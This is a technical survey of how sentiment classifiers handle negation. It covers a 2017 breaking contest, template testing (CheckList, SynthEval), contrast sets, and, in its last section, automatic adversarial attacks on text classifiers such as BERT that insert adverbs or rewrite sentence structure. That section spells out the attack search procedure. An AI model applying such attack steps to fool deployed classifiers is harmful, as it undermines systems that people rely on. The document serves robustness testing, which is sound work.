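Here *N* is the number of classifiers, acc(*i*) is the accuracy of classifier *i* on the development sentences, broken(*i*, *j*) is the number of team *j*'s examples that broke classifier *i*, and |*D*ⱼ| is the number of examples team *j* submitted. The sum runs over all the classifiers.

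Suppose a team submits 50 pairs against two classifiers. Classifier A has an accuracy of 0.80 and 30 pairs break it, which contributes 0.80 × 30/50 = 0.48. Classifier B has an accuracy of 0.60 and 40 pairs break it, which contributes the same amount, 0.60 × 40/50 = 0.48, because each break counts for less against a less accurate classifier. The team's score is the average, 0.48, or 48 on the organisers' percentage scale.

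In practice, the weight seems to have been each classifier's F1 on the original, unedited sentences rather than its development accuracy. Both Li and colleagues and Mahler and colleagues describe it this way. F1 is a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect.

| Breaker team | Score |
|---|---|
| Utrecht | 31.17 |
| Ohio State | 28.66 |
| Melbourne | 19.28 |
| VTeX | 7.48 |

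The organisers ranked the builders' systems both by average F1 on all test sentences, original and edited, and by the share of test cases that broke each system.

| Classifier | Average F1 | Published share of broken cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 0.528 | 25.43% |
| Convolutional network trained on phrases | 0.518 | 24.39% |
| Bag of n-grams | 0.510 | 24.74% |
| Convolutional network trained on sentences | 0.490 | 28.57% |
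| DCNN | 0.483 | 25.09% |
| Tree-based network | 0.457 | 25.96% |

### Why the published break rates are too low

Ohio State's pairs broke the classifiers 72.6% of the time, yet the organisers list only 24% to 29% of cases as broken. Easier pairs from the other teams account for only part of the difference. The most likely explanation is that the organisers divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences. There are twice as many sentences as pairs, so this would halve every break rate.

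Li and colleagues published the organisers' figures for each breaker team, and these support the explanation. Ohio State's rates range from 34.34% to 39.39%, and their mean of 36.3% is half of 72.6%. The DCNN's rate of 34.84% can't be a share of 99 pairs, because that would mean about 34½ broken pairs. It does match 69 out of 198 sentences, which is 34.85%, apart from the rounding. As a share of the 99 pairs, 69 broken pairs is 69.7%.

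The other teams' rates match whole numbers of broken pairs if Melbourne had 84 sentences, Utrecht 98 and VTeX 194. With Ohio State's 198, the total is 574. Strawman's 25.43% of that total is 146 broken pairs, and the phrase-trained network's 24.39% is 140. The difference of six matches the number of cases Cho gives for the gap between these two classifiers.

This is an inference from the published tables, but so many figures agree with it that coincidence is very unlikely. Dividing by the number of pairs instead gives the following break rates.

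| Classifier | Ohio State (99 pairs) | Utrecht (49) | Melbourne (42) | VTeX (97) | All pairs (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 71% | 80% | 45% | 19% | 51% |
| Phrase-trained network | 71% | 67% | 45% | 19% | 49% |
| Bag of n-grams | 77% | 73% | 40% | 13% | 49% |
| Sentence-trained network | 79% | 80% | 79% | 14% | 57% |
| DCNN | 70% | 73% | 43% | 22% | 50% |
| Tree-based network | 69% | 73% | 55% | 23% | 52% |

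The error halves every team's rate, so it doesn't change their order. It also halves the breaker scores. Ohio State's 28.66 is its average weight of 0.79 multiplied by 36.3, so the score per pair would be about 57.

The results look worse when counted by pairs. Li and colleagues found the published figures reassuring, writing that about a third of the breakers' examples had fooled the systems and that each classifier could handle more than half of them. But the hand-written pairs from Ohio State and Utrecht broke the classifiers almost three times out of four.

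A classifier that ignored every edit would have failed on all 87 of Ohio State's label-changing pairs and none of the 12 label-preserving ones, for a break rate of 88%. The six real classifiers did only somewhat better, with break rates of 69% to 79%.

### Reading the rankings

Strawman led by only 0.010 in F1 and came fourth when the organisers ranked the classifiers by break rate, so its first place is easy to overrate. Still, the result counts against the expectation that more elaborate designs would handle these edits better. Li and colleagues had expected the tree-based network and the DCNN to do well on complex grammar, and could not explain why they didn't.

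A mismatch in labels may be part of the explanation. The contest had no neutral label, so when the tree-based network and the DCNN gave neutral answers, as they sometimes did, those answers always counted as wrong. Mahler and colleagues noticed that this lowered the two systems' F1 but also made their break rates look better, because a pair with two wrong answers is not a break. The tree-based network had the lowest break rate on Ohio State's pairs and one of the lowest F1 scores, so its break rate isn't a clean test of whether grammatical structure helps.

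Melbourne had tuned its attack against the sentence-trained network, which partly explains the network's poor break rate. Melbourne's pairs broke it 79% of the time, compared with 40% to 55% for the others. Without Melbourne's pairs, the network's overall rate falls from 57% to 53%, less than two points above Strawman's. Pairs developed against one classifier can reveal a weakness in it, but they don't allow a fair comparison with other classifiers.

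The fairest comparison is between Melbourne's two networks, which shared a design but had different training data. Excluding Melbourne's pairs, 121 of the remaining 245 broke the phrase-trained network and 131 broke the sentence-trained one. The difference is small, but in the direction one would expect if labelled phrases help a classifier learn what individual expressions contribute. Li and colleagues suspected that the sentence-trained network had learned accidental patterns, such as treating "the performance is" as praise because it occurred more often in positive reviews.

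They also judged that their networks handled an added "not" or "un-" fairly well but handled comparisons badly, such as a change from "more than" to "less than". They gave no separate counts for these edits. Ohio State's examples are partly consistent with this, since "unconvincing" fooled four classifiers and "laugh less" fooled all six, but a few chosen examples can't establish which kinds of edit are harder.

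### Doubts about the pairs

The contest treated the breakers' own labels as correct, but Ettinger and colleagues later found some of them questionable. They had collected extra labels from online workers for teams to consult, but had not used these to approve the pairs. They recommended having outside readers check at least the labels that a builder or a rival breaker disputes. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil also warned that other people might not share their judgements, because some of their sentences had several plausible readings.

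Some of the edited sentences have debatable labels. The Ohio State team changed "could have been a family blockbuster" to "should have been a family blockbuster" and labelled the new version positive. Five classifiers gave it a different label, but many readers would hear disappointment in both versions. In another pair, the team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" in a sentence about a film that swoons "in its own weird embrace". All six classifiers labelled both versions negative, and Ettinger and colleagues concluded that none of them could detect the positive effect of "just willing enough". But the edited sentence still calls the film "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive)", so its true label may be negative, in which case all six classifiers labelled both versions correctly.

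Some pairs were only loosely minimal. Ohio State meant to test knowledge of genres by turning a romantic comedy into a horror film, but the edit also changed "a grim excuse for" to "a grimly compelling", which is praise in any genre. Melbourne swapped "American drama" and "this" in "American drama doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this". Four classifiers broke on that pair and two got both sentences wrong. Ettinger and colleagues found it hard to say what caused the failures because the edit rearranged so much of the sentence. They wanted future contests to define a minimal pair more precisely and have someone outside the team review each one.

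Edited sentences can also sound odd. Mahler and colleagues admitted that "has quite brought it off" strikes many readers as archaic or pretentious without the "not". They tried to write sentences that could appear in a real review, but had no way to measure their success, and thought that unnatural text would probably break a classifier more easily. VTeX's output included "such a adventurous package", which has a grammatical error that would rarely have appeared in the classifiers' training data.

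Finally, there were too few examples of each construction. Ohio State struggled to reach the 100 pairs the organisers had asked for, because few of the available sentences suited each edit. Utrecht and Melbourne managed about half that number. Ohio State didn't test whether the differences between its strategies were larger than chance would produce, partly because it doubted that its examples were representative of hard sentences in real reviews. Ettinger and colleagues wanted several pairs for every construction before drawing firm conclusions. They suggested letting breakers write both sentences from scratch, so they wouldn't need to find a suitable review to edit.

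## Testing a classifier with templates, rewritten text and hard examples

The breakers in the 2017 contest wrote some revealing pairs, but rarely more than a few for any one construction. Researchers have since produced more examples by filling sentence patterns with words from lists, rewriting real reviews, collecting ordinary sentences that several classifiers get wrong, or running a script that inserts and removes "not". The scores from these methods measure different things, and the same classifier can do well on one kind of test and very badly on another.

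### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method taken from software engineering, where testers often judge a program only by what it does with chosen inputs. The researchers also released free software for the method.

The tester begins by drawing up a table. Each row is a capability, meaning something the classifier ought to be able to do, such as cope with typing errors, follow the order of events or handle negation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and expect testers to add their own. The columns are three types of test:

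- A minimum functionality test consists of short, simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
- An invariance test applies a label-preserving edit to existing text, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. The classifier fails if its prediction changes.
- A directional expectation test applies an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction. The classifier fails if, for example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet makes the predicted sentiment more positive.

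Invariance tests check for over-sensitivity. Directional tests can check for over-stability if the edit should reverse the label. Both compare one prediction with another, so testers can run them on unlabelled text. However, a classifier can pass an invariance test by giving both texts the same wrong label. All the negation results that Ribeiro and colleagues report come from minimum functionality tests.

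Testers can write a template with slots, list the words that can fill each slot, and let software produce every combination. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example for airline reviews, with the pattern "*opening*, given *remark*, that *subject* *verb* *determiner* *noun*".

| Slot | Fillers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | I don't think, I can't say, I wouldn't say | 3 |
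| Remark | that I am from Brazil, my history with airplanes | 2 |
| Subject | I, we | 2 |
| Verb | like, enjoy, appreciate, love, recommend, admire, value, welcome | 8 |
| Determiner | this, that, the | 3 |
| Noun | flight, seat, pilot | 3 |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 864 sentences, all with a negative label. One of them is "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." A ninth verb would add 108 sentences but very little information, because they would have the same structure as the other 864. The number of templates is a better measure of a test's thoroughness than the number of cases.

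CheckList can also use RoBERTa to suggest words for a template's slots. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive, negative and neutral lists.

### What CheckList found

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The table gives the percentage of cases each system got wrong.

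| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
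| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The sentence about the plane is hard because "wasn't" comes last and the reader has to supply the missing "awful". In the sentence about the pilot, a neutral remark separates the negator from "great". The commercial services failed almost every time on both, and got similar results when Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the tests in April 2020. These figures are old and don't show how well the three companies' current products perform.

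Models with similar accuracy on an ordinary test can differ widely in how well they handle negation. BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the Treebank's usual test, and 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences in it that contain some form of negation. But on the sentence about the plane, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

CheckList also helped Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its models carefully and had its own benchmark for negation. In a session of about five hours, the team thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

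Ribeiro and colleagues then ran a controlled study in which 18 people had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Participants with no special help wrote an average of 5.8 tests with about 7 cases each, and found 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those who had the list of capabilities and the template software averaged 13.5 tests with about 198 cases each, and found 6.2 such bugs. People without templates sometimes thought to test negation but missed the bug because they tried too few variations. The study had six people in each group and used a different task, so we can't tell from it how much time templates would save in testing sentiment classifiers.

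### Letting a language model suggest the tests

Templates still take work. Xing and colleagues estimate that one person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates, and half a day to two days to write a full set. Templates also cover only the problems their writer thinks of.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used a language model to look for problems first. Their method, SynthEval, has three steps:

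1. The language model LLaMA 2 writes 100,000 sentences, each prompted by five words from a film review.
2. The classifier and LLaMA 2 both label every sentence. The software ranks the sentences by how far apart the two models' probabilities are and keeps the top 10,000.
3. People read through these, look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes and turn each pattern into a template.

People provide the correct labels, so LLaMA 2 is only needed to help them find promising sentences. But if both models make the same mistake, the sentence gets a low rank and nobody looks at it. Some patterns are also hard to turn into templates. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often misclassified irony, but couldn't write a template for it.

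They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a large RoBERTa model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets. Both scored above 90% on the Treebank. The next table gives the percentage of cases each model got right for some of the negation templates. "Book" stands for any of 83 nouns, "nice" for any of 36 positive adjectives and "awful" for any of 17 negative ones.

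| Template | True label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful. | positive | 99.8 | 100 |
| I don't think this book is awful. | positive | 46.9 | 70.5 |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book. | positive | 6.0 | 91.5 |
| I can't find anything nice to say about this book. | negative | 88.7 | 99.2 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't nice. | positive | 0 | 76.9 |
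| It isn't true that this book isn't awful. | negative | 35.1 | 97.5 |

Some of these labels are disputable. Readers don't reliably take "not terrible" as praise, and CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for negated criticism. SynthEval's classifiers had only two labels, so "negative" might be a defensible label for "I don't think this book is awful". But DistilBERT labelled "This book is not awful" positive almost every time, and moving the negation to "I don't think" changed the label in about half the cases. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so when their labels differ, DistilBERT must have got one of them wrong.

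The errors on double negatives suggest a more specific fault, that DistilBERT treats two negators as one. It labelled every sentence like "It isn't true that this book isn't nice" negative, and most of those with "awful" instead of "nice" positive.

Zhao and colleagues also reversed opinions without negation, by following a sentence like "I thought this book was awful" with a retraction such as "I was wrong." Their RoBERTa model got only 10.2% of these cases right.

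Other researchers have automated more of the process. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, grouped similar Amazon reviews and prompted a language model to write minimum functionality tests from the groups. Xing and colleagues had language models write the templates as well, then checked the labels by taking a vote across several models.

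Voting is risky for negation because models often share a weakness. In the CheckList results, four of the five systems got the sentence about the plane wrong at least 84.8% of the time. A vote among the five would usually have replaced the correct label with a wrong one. People should check at least a sample from each template, especially where the models agree with each other but disagree with the intended label.

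### Contrast sets

Template sentences are short and fairly similar, and few sound like real reviews. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) started from real test items instead. An expert changes each item slightly, usually so that the true label reverses. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

A classifier gets credit for a set only if it labels every member correctly. This score is called consistency:

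consistency = number of sets with every label correct / number of sets

High consistency is much harder to achieve than high accuracy. If every set is a pair with opposite labels, a classifier that calls everything positive has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of zero. Flipping a coin for each example gives an expected consistency of 25%.

For the IMDb collection, three annotators spent about 70 hours rewriting and checking 588 reviews, or about seven minutes each. They started from the same reviews that crowd workers had revised for an earlier study, and used 488 of them for the final test. In one review, they changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick by the end" to "quite happy by the end".

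BERT labelled 93.8% of the original reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the rewritten ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. To check whether the rewritten reviews were simply harder to understand, Gardner and colleagues had team members who hadn't written the edits label a sample of at least 100 reviews in both versions. They got 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the rewritten ones right, so unclear writing explains almost none of BERT's drop.

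The figures also show that BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong. It got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the rewritten reviews wrong, which adds up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of pairs on which it failed. (The share of failed pairs can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) In nearly every failed pair, then, BERT gave both versions the same label although the opinion had reversed. In the terms of the 2017 contest, its break rate was about 22%.

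That is far below the contest classifiers' 69% to 79% on Ohio State's pairs, but the two tests aren't comparable. The contest's breakers looked for a single change that would fool a classifier. The IMDb annotators often changed several opinion words in one review, which gave BERT several clues to the new label.

Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept models out of the editing, which avoids the bias in Melbourne's contest pairs.

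A developer can't cite the IMDb score of 77.8% as evidence about negation in particular. Some edits add "not", as when "the weakest part of the movie" becomes "not the weakest part", but many swap one opinion word for another. Gardner and colleagues recommend recording what each edit is meant to test before running the classifier. They did so for a dataset about the order of events but give no such breakdown for the film reviews.

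A high score would also be weaker evidence than a low one, because the annotators wrote only one of a huge number of possible new versions of each review. A classifier that fails on that version gets something wrong close to the original review, but one that passes could still get other versions wrong.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues thought label-changing edits would be very hard to automate, because the program would usually have to understand sentiment already. Language models have since made this automation practical. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) uses a language model to write the contrast sets and scores classifiers with the same consistency measure. This saves most of the seven minutes per review, but someone still has to check that each label reversed.

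### Ordinary sentences that every classifier gets wrong

People who write or edit test sentences decide in advance what might be difficult. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Jeremy Barnes, Lilja Øvrelid and Erik Velldal instead used classifiers' errors to find difficult sentences. They trained BERT, two recurrent networks and a simple word-count model on six collections of news, tweets, microblogs, and hotel, film and product reviews. They then gathered the test sentences that all four classifiers got wrong and removed those with a faulty label, which left 836 sentences, or 11.7% of the test material.

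Barnes and colleagues marked 97 sentences as involving negation before they removed the faulty labels. That number alone doesn't show that negation causes errors, since the classifiers also got many negated sentences right. The researchers therefore compared negated sentences that the classifiers got wrong with ones they got right.

They ruled out several explanations. No negator was notably harder than the rest. The average distance between the negator and the opinion word was nearly the same in the errors (2.7 words) as in the correct answers (2.5 words). Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", was more common among the errors, but it accounted for only 8% of them, compared with 3% of the correct answers.

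The big difference between the correctly and wrongly labelled sentences was whether the negation affected the opinion. The opinion lay outside the negation scope, so "not" had no effect on it, in 80% of the correctly labelled sentences but only 25% of the wrongly labelled ones.

Negation was irrelevant in 80% of the correct answers and 25% of the errors, so the odds of a correct answer were 12 times as high when the negation was irrelevant: (80/20) ÷ (25/75) = 12. If a classifier ignored every negator and was otherwise perfect, the figures would be 100% and 0%. The actual figures are less extreme but show a strong tendency in the same direction. The gap between 80% and 25% is why Barnes and colleagues think classifiers learn to ignore most negation.

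The selection of sentences probably exaggerates the effect. A sentence entered the collection only if the word-count model also misclassified it, and that model can't connect "not" with the word it negates, so sentences in which negation matters were more likely to be included. The comparison also can't distinguish a classifier that ignores "not" from one that detects it but miscalculates its effect. To tell these apart, a tester needs minimal pairs with and without the negator.

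A separate study, *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022), supports the main point without relying on shared errors. It examined all 263 sentences with negation in the Treebank's two-label development set, counting negative prefixes and suffixes as well as words like "not". In 63% of the sentences, deleting the negation would not change the true label. RoBERTa's F1 was 0.95 on those sentences and 0.86 on the ones where negation mattered.

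The sentences where negation matters make up about 11% of the 872 in the development set, so they have little effect on overall accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 16.0% of sentences in the Treebank as a whole, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English.

A collection of hard sentences can also show whether a change to a classifier helped. Barnes and colleagues trained BERT once on the Treebank's full sentences and once on its separately labelled phrases. Accuracy on the hard sentences with negation rose from 23.9% to 38.6%, while accuracy on the whole collection rose from 23.0% to 31.1%. Some of the improvement was guaranteed, because the Treebank sentences in the collection were chosen partly because the sentence-trained BERT got them wrong. It therefore scored zero on them, and almost any other model would have done better. The larger gain on negation is still some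 evidence that phrase labels help with it.

### Negating text with a script

The method that takes the least work is to have a program insert "not". Flores and Hao (2022) tried this in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, on classifiers that label news as real or fake. Sentiment analysis is a different task, but the same editing method can be used there and has the same problems.

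Flores and Hao's script looked for sentences with a subject like "he" or "the film" and negated the verb, changing "is" to "is not" or "should" to "should not", for example. If a sentence was already negative, the script removed the "not". They assumed that an ideal detector would give a text and its negation opposite labels. In a second test, they deleted adverbs such as "totally" and "absolutely" from fake news. These deletions shouldn't change the label.

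One BERT model was fine-tuned on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements, and another on articles from the 2016 US election. The table gives the share of texts whose predicted label changed.

| Edit | Expected result | LIAR model | Election news model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the sentences | label changes | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Remove strengthening adverbs | label stays the same | 0.0% | 0.9% |

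The models failed on negation and passed the adverb test, but Flores and Hao acknowledge that their models may not respond to adverb edits, in which case passing is weak evidence of robustness.

The 15.5% isn't a sign of understanding either, because the LIAR model labelled only 57.5% of ordinary statements correctly. That is barely better than guessing, and an unreliable model may change its answer for no good reason. The election news model was 98.8% accurate but almost never reacted to negation, so it probably relied on something other than the claims in the articles.

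The expected result is also doubtful, because a made-up article doesn't become accurate when a script adds "not" to some of its sentences. Sentiment tests have a similar problem. In "The director, who is French, has made a wonderful film", changing "is" to "is not" doesn't affect the praise, so a classifier that rightly keeps its answer would fail the test. Removing "not" from "The film is not only funny but moving" leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense.

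Testers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the edited texts. If the true label reversed in 70 out of 100, a perfect classifier would change its prediction on about 70% of the edited texts, so a score of 65% could be excellent and 95% would be a bad sign. Checking every text in a smaller set and dropping the faulty ones is better still, because the overall rate doesn't show whether the classifier changed its prediction on the right texts.

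### Choosing and combining the tests

A tester who doesn't yet know what a classifier gets wrong should start with real text from the place where the classifier will be used. The tester can then compare its errors with a sample of its correct answers, as Barnes and colleagues did, and mark in both groups whether each negation affects the opinion. If the errors contain many more negations that affect the opinion, the next step is to find which constructions are responsible.

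Templates are good for testing suspected constructions. Each construction gets its own template, filled with words whose negation has a clear label. Every template should also have a version without the negator and a version with the opposite adjective. Otherwise, a classifier that leans towards "negative" will pass "I can't find anything nice to say about this book" because of that bias. DistilBERT scored 88.7% on that template and 6.0% on the version with "awful".

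Results for positive and negative adjectives should be reported separately. SynthEval's word lists produce 2,988 sentences with positive adjectives and 1,411 with negative ones. On "I can't find anything…", DistilBERT would score 62% if a tester pooled the sentences, but 47% if the tester averaged the scores for the two versions. The difference comes entirely from the lengths of the word lists, and readers couldn't tell from either score that DistilBERT almost always fails on one version.

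A failure rate from a template doesn't measure how often users will run into the problem. A contrast set is more convincing evidence for a claim about real reviews. Rewriting 100 reviews at seven minutes each takes about 12 hours. A consistency of 78% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which falls to about 4 with 488 pairs. A tester who cares mainly about negation should change only the negation in each review, or at least tag the negation edits and report them separately.

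Scripts are most useful for repeated checks. Once people have removed the faulty edits, a company can rerun the same texts whenever it updates its classifier and look at any predictions that changed. Saved templates work equally well for this. Both kinds of test should include edits that change the label and edits that preserve it.

Some templates and rewritten reviews should stay hidden from the developers. If they train the classifier on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", it may learn only that sentence pattern. A fair retest needs the same kind of negation in a structure the classifier hasn't seen, such as "Everyone warned me the hotel was dirty. It wasn't."

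## Automatic attacks that change adverbs or sentence structure

An automatic attack searches for an edit that makes a particular classifier fail, whereas templates and rewritten reviews test edits that somebody chose in advance. The search may try hundreds of versions of a review before one works. Melbourne's team used a search like this to make its pairs for the 2017 contest. Later attacks delete adverbs, insert them or rebuild the whole sentence, and many cut accuracy to well below chance. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because a search can also succeed by changing the review's meaning.

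### How the search works

Most of these attacks follow the same steps:

1. Take a text that the classifier labels correctly, and note its confidence in that label.
2. Estimate how much each word contributes to that confidence, for example by deleting the word and running the classifier again.
3. Starting with the most influential word, list the permitted edits, such as deleting it, replacing it with a synonym or putting an adverb in front of it.
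4. Keep the edit that lowers the confidence most.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word, until the attack runs out of edits or reaches a set limit.

A "black-box" attack uses only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, while a "white-box" attack also uses the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each word's vector would affect the classifier's error. Researchers report either the classifier's accuracy after the attack or the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an edit that causes the intended error.

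These steps don't check the true label. The program counts every changed prediction as the classifier's mistake, on the assumption that the permitted edits preserve the label. But making a review less positive is an easy way to lower a good classifier's confidence that it is positive, and a search with loose limits will find such edits. The same assumption restricts these attacks to finding over-sensitivity, where the classifier changes its prediction even though the true label stays the same.

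### Deleting and inserting adverbs

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, wrote special rules for adverbs. Their attack first measures how much each word *w* contributes to the classifier's label *y* for a text *s*:

- if the label stays the same without *w*: *C*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *s*) − *p*(*y* | *s* without *w*)
- if the label changes to *y*′ without *w*: *C*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *s*) + *p*(*y*′ | *s* without *w*)

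Here *p*(*y* | *s*) is the probability that the classifier gives to label *y*. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.70, that word contributes 0.20. If the probability falls to 0.40 instead, the label changes to "negative", which now has a probability of 0.60, and the word contributes 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. With two labels, a word's contribution is at most 0.5 if the label stays the same and at least 1 if it changes, so words that flip the label on their own always rank first. Rerunning the classifier for every word of a long review is slow, so Samanta and Mehta approximate the contributions with gradients.

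The attack then takes the words in order of contribution:

- If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, the attack deletes it.
- Otherwise, it picks a candidate from a pool of words, choosing the one that contributes least to the current label. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, it inserts the candidate before the adjective.
- In all other cases, it replaces the word with the candidate.

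The pool contains synonyms, typos that are also real words (such as "god" for "good"), and genre keywords. A genre keyword suggests one sentiment in reviews of a certain genre and the opposite sentiment in film reviews generally. Samanta and Mehta point out that "hilarious" is praise for a comedy but not for a horror film.

An invented example shows both adverb rules. A classifier labels "It was a thoroughly decent film" positive with a probability of 0.80. Removing "thoroughly" lowers the probability to 0.62, a contribution of 0.18. Removing "decent" instead lowers it to 0.66, a contribution of 0.14, and the other words contribute almost nothing. The attack first deletes "thoroughly" because it is an influential adverb. The label is still positive, so the attack moves on to "decent". If the best candidate is the adverb "fairly", the sentence becomes "It was a fairly decent film". The probability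 drops to 0.45, the label changes to negative and the search stops. Readers would still take the sentence as mild praise, so in this case the classifier is wrong.

Samanta and Mehta attacked a convolutional network on IMDb reviews of action films, comedies and dramas.

| | With genre keywords | Without genre keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 74.53% | 74.53% |
| Accuracy on attacked reviews | 32.55% | 57.31% |
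| Reviews whose label the attack changed | 90.64% | 42.76% |
| Accuracy on original reviews after retraining | 78.00% | 78.81% |
| Accuracy on attacked reviews after retraining | 78.46% | 78.21% |

The network was weak to begin with, since classifiers based on simple word counts reach about 88% accuracy on IMDb. Accuracy stayed as high as 32.55% even though the attack changed 90.64% of the labels, probably because the search starts from the classifier's own label, not the true one, so flipping a wrong answer makes it right. If the attack flipped right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would be about 30% with genre keywords and 54% without, close to the published figures.

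Without genre keywords, the adverb edits, synonyms and typing errors together lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Samanta and Mehta didn't measure the adverb rules separately, so it is unclear how much of that drop they caused.

Some of the printed examples don't preserve the meaning. In a favourable review of a vampire film, the attack changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner", turning a compliment into a complaint. It also changed "vicious blood suckers" to "horrible blood suckers". An adverb edit in another review is easier to defend. The reviewer complained that a film's stories never formed "a meaningful whole", and the attack inserted "greatly" before "meaningful". This softens the complaint slightly but doesn't turn it into praise.

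Samanta and Mehta justify adverb edits by describing an error that their attack does not find. They think that "The movie was extremely fair" is negative, whereas "The movie was fair" could be positive or negative, and that a classifier might miss the change because it gives "extremely" little weight. Many readers would disagree that the first sentence is negative. Even if it is, a classifier that missed the change would be over-stable, and this attack finds only over-sensitivity.

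After training on attacked versions of the training reviews, the network did as well on attacked test reviews as on the originals. But Samanta and Mehta don't say that they ran the attack again on the retrained network. If they reused the old attacked reviews, the 78% result shows only that the network had learned to handle edits that fooled its earlier version. A new search might find other edits that fool the retrained network.

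### Adding an adverb to a negated phrase

*Model Robustness with Text Classification* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses gradients to find adverbs that raise a classifier's error. The attack inserts these adverbs before adjectives and uses BERT to reject any that don't fit the sentence. The paper tests the attack on a convolutional network that classifies Amazon electronics reviews, and two of its examples show how adverbs and negation can interact.

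One reviewer wrote that a navigation device was "not beneficial". Changing this to "not enormously beneficial" lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.76 to 0.35. Another reviewer, angry about faulty discs, asked why nobody sells "trustworthy products" any more. Adding "highly" before "trustworthy" lowered the probability from 0.91 to 0.48, although both edited reviews are still plainly complaints.

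"Not enormously beneficial" is a weaker criticism than "not beneficial", so some drop in the network's confidence would be reasonable, but the label should not change, because the reviewer says elsewhere that the device lacks basic features. The network probably treats "enormously" and "highly" as signs of praise even when they strengthen a negated word.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides software that inserts adverbs without a search and without needing to query the classifier. Every classifier gets the same sentences, so failure rates are easier to compare between systems.

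### Rewriting the whole sentence

Adding or deleting an adverb leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to express the same content with a different grammatical structure.

Training the network required many pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. The starting point was a collection of English sentences with Czech counterparts. Pairing each English sentence with a program's translation of the Czech back into English gave more than 50 million pairs. A parser then worked out the structure of both sentences in each pair. The network's task was to take one sentence and the structure of the other, and produce the other sentence.

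A full grammatical structure is too complicated for a user to specify, so Iyyer and colleagues let the user choose a template that contains only the top two levels. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. When the network received only a template, it often lost the meaning or produced short, formulaic sentences. Iyyer and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages:

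1. One network takes the original sentence's structure and the chosen template, and fills in a complete target structure.
2. A second network takes the original sentence and the target structure, and writes the paraphrase.

A filter then discards paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the original or score too low on an automatic measure of similar meaning.

Iyyer and colleagues used ten sentence-structure templates, drawn at random from the 20 most common, to paraphrase each sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The attack doesn't search for words that lower the classifier's confidence. They counted a sentence as broken if an LSTM labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase wrongly. They broke 41.8% of the sentences, compared with 20.2% for ordinary back-translation, which mostly changes words and keeps the structure. The figure isn't comparable with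 the break rates from the 2017 contest, because the attack had up to ten chances per sentence.

Iyyer and colleagues then asked three people to label each of 100 paraphrases that had fooled the LSTM. Their answers matched the original label 77.1% of the time. Multiplying that rate by the 41.8% of sentences the attack broke suggests that it broke roughly 32% with a valid paraphrase. The match rate for ordinary back-translation was lower, at 68.1%, so controlling the structure didn't make the paraphrases less faithful.

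One of the successful paraphrases mainly reorders the sentence. The LSTM correctly labelled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as negative, but got "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" wrong. Both versions contain the same negator and nearly the same words, so the change in order must be the main cause of the error.

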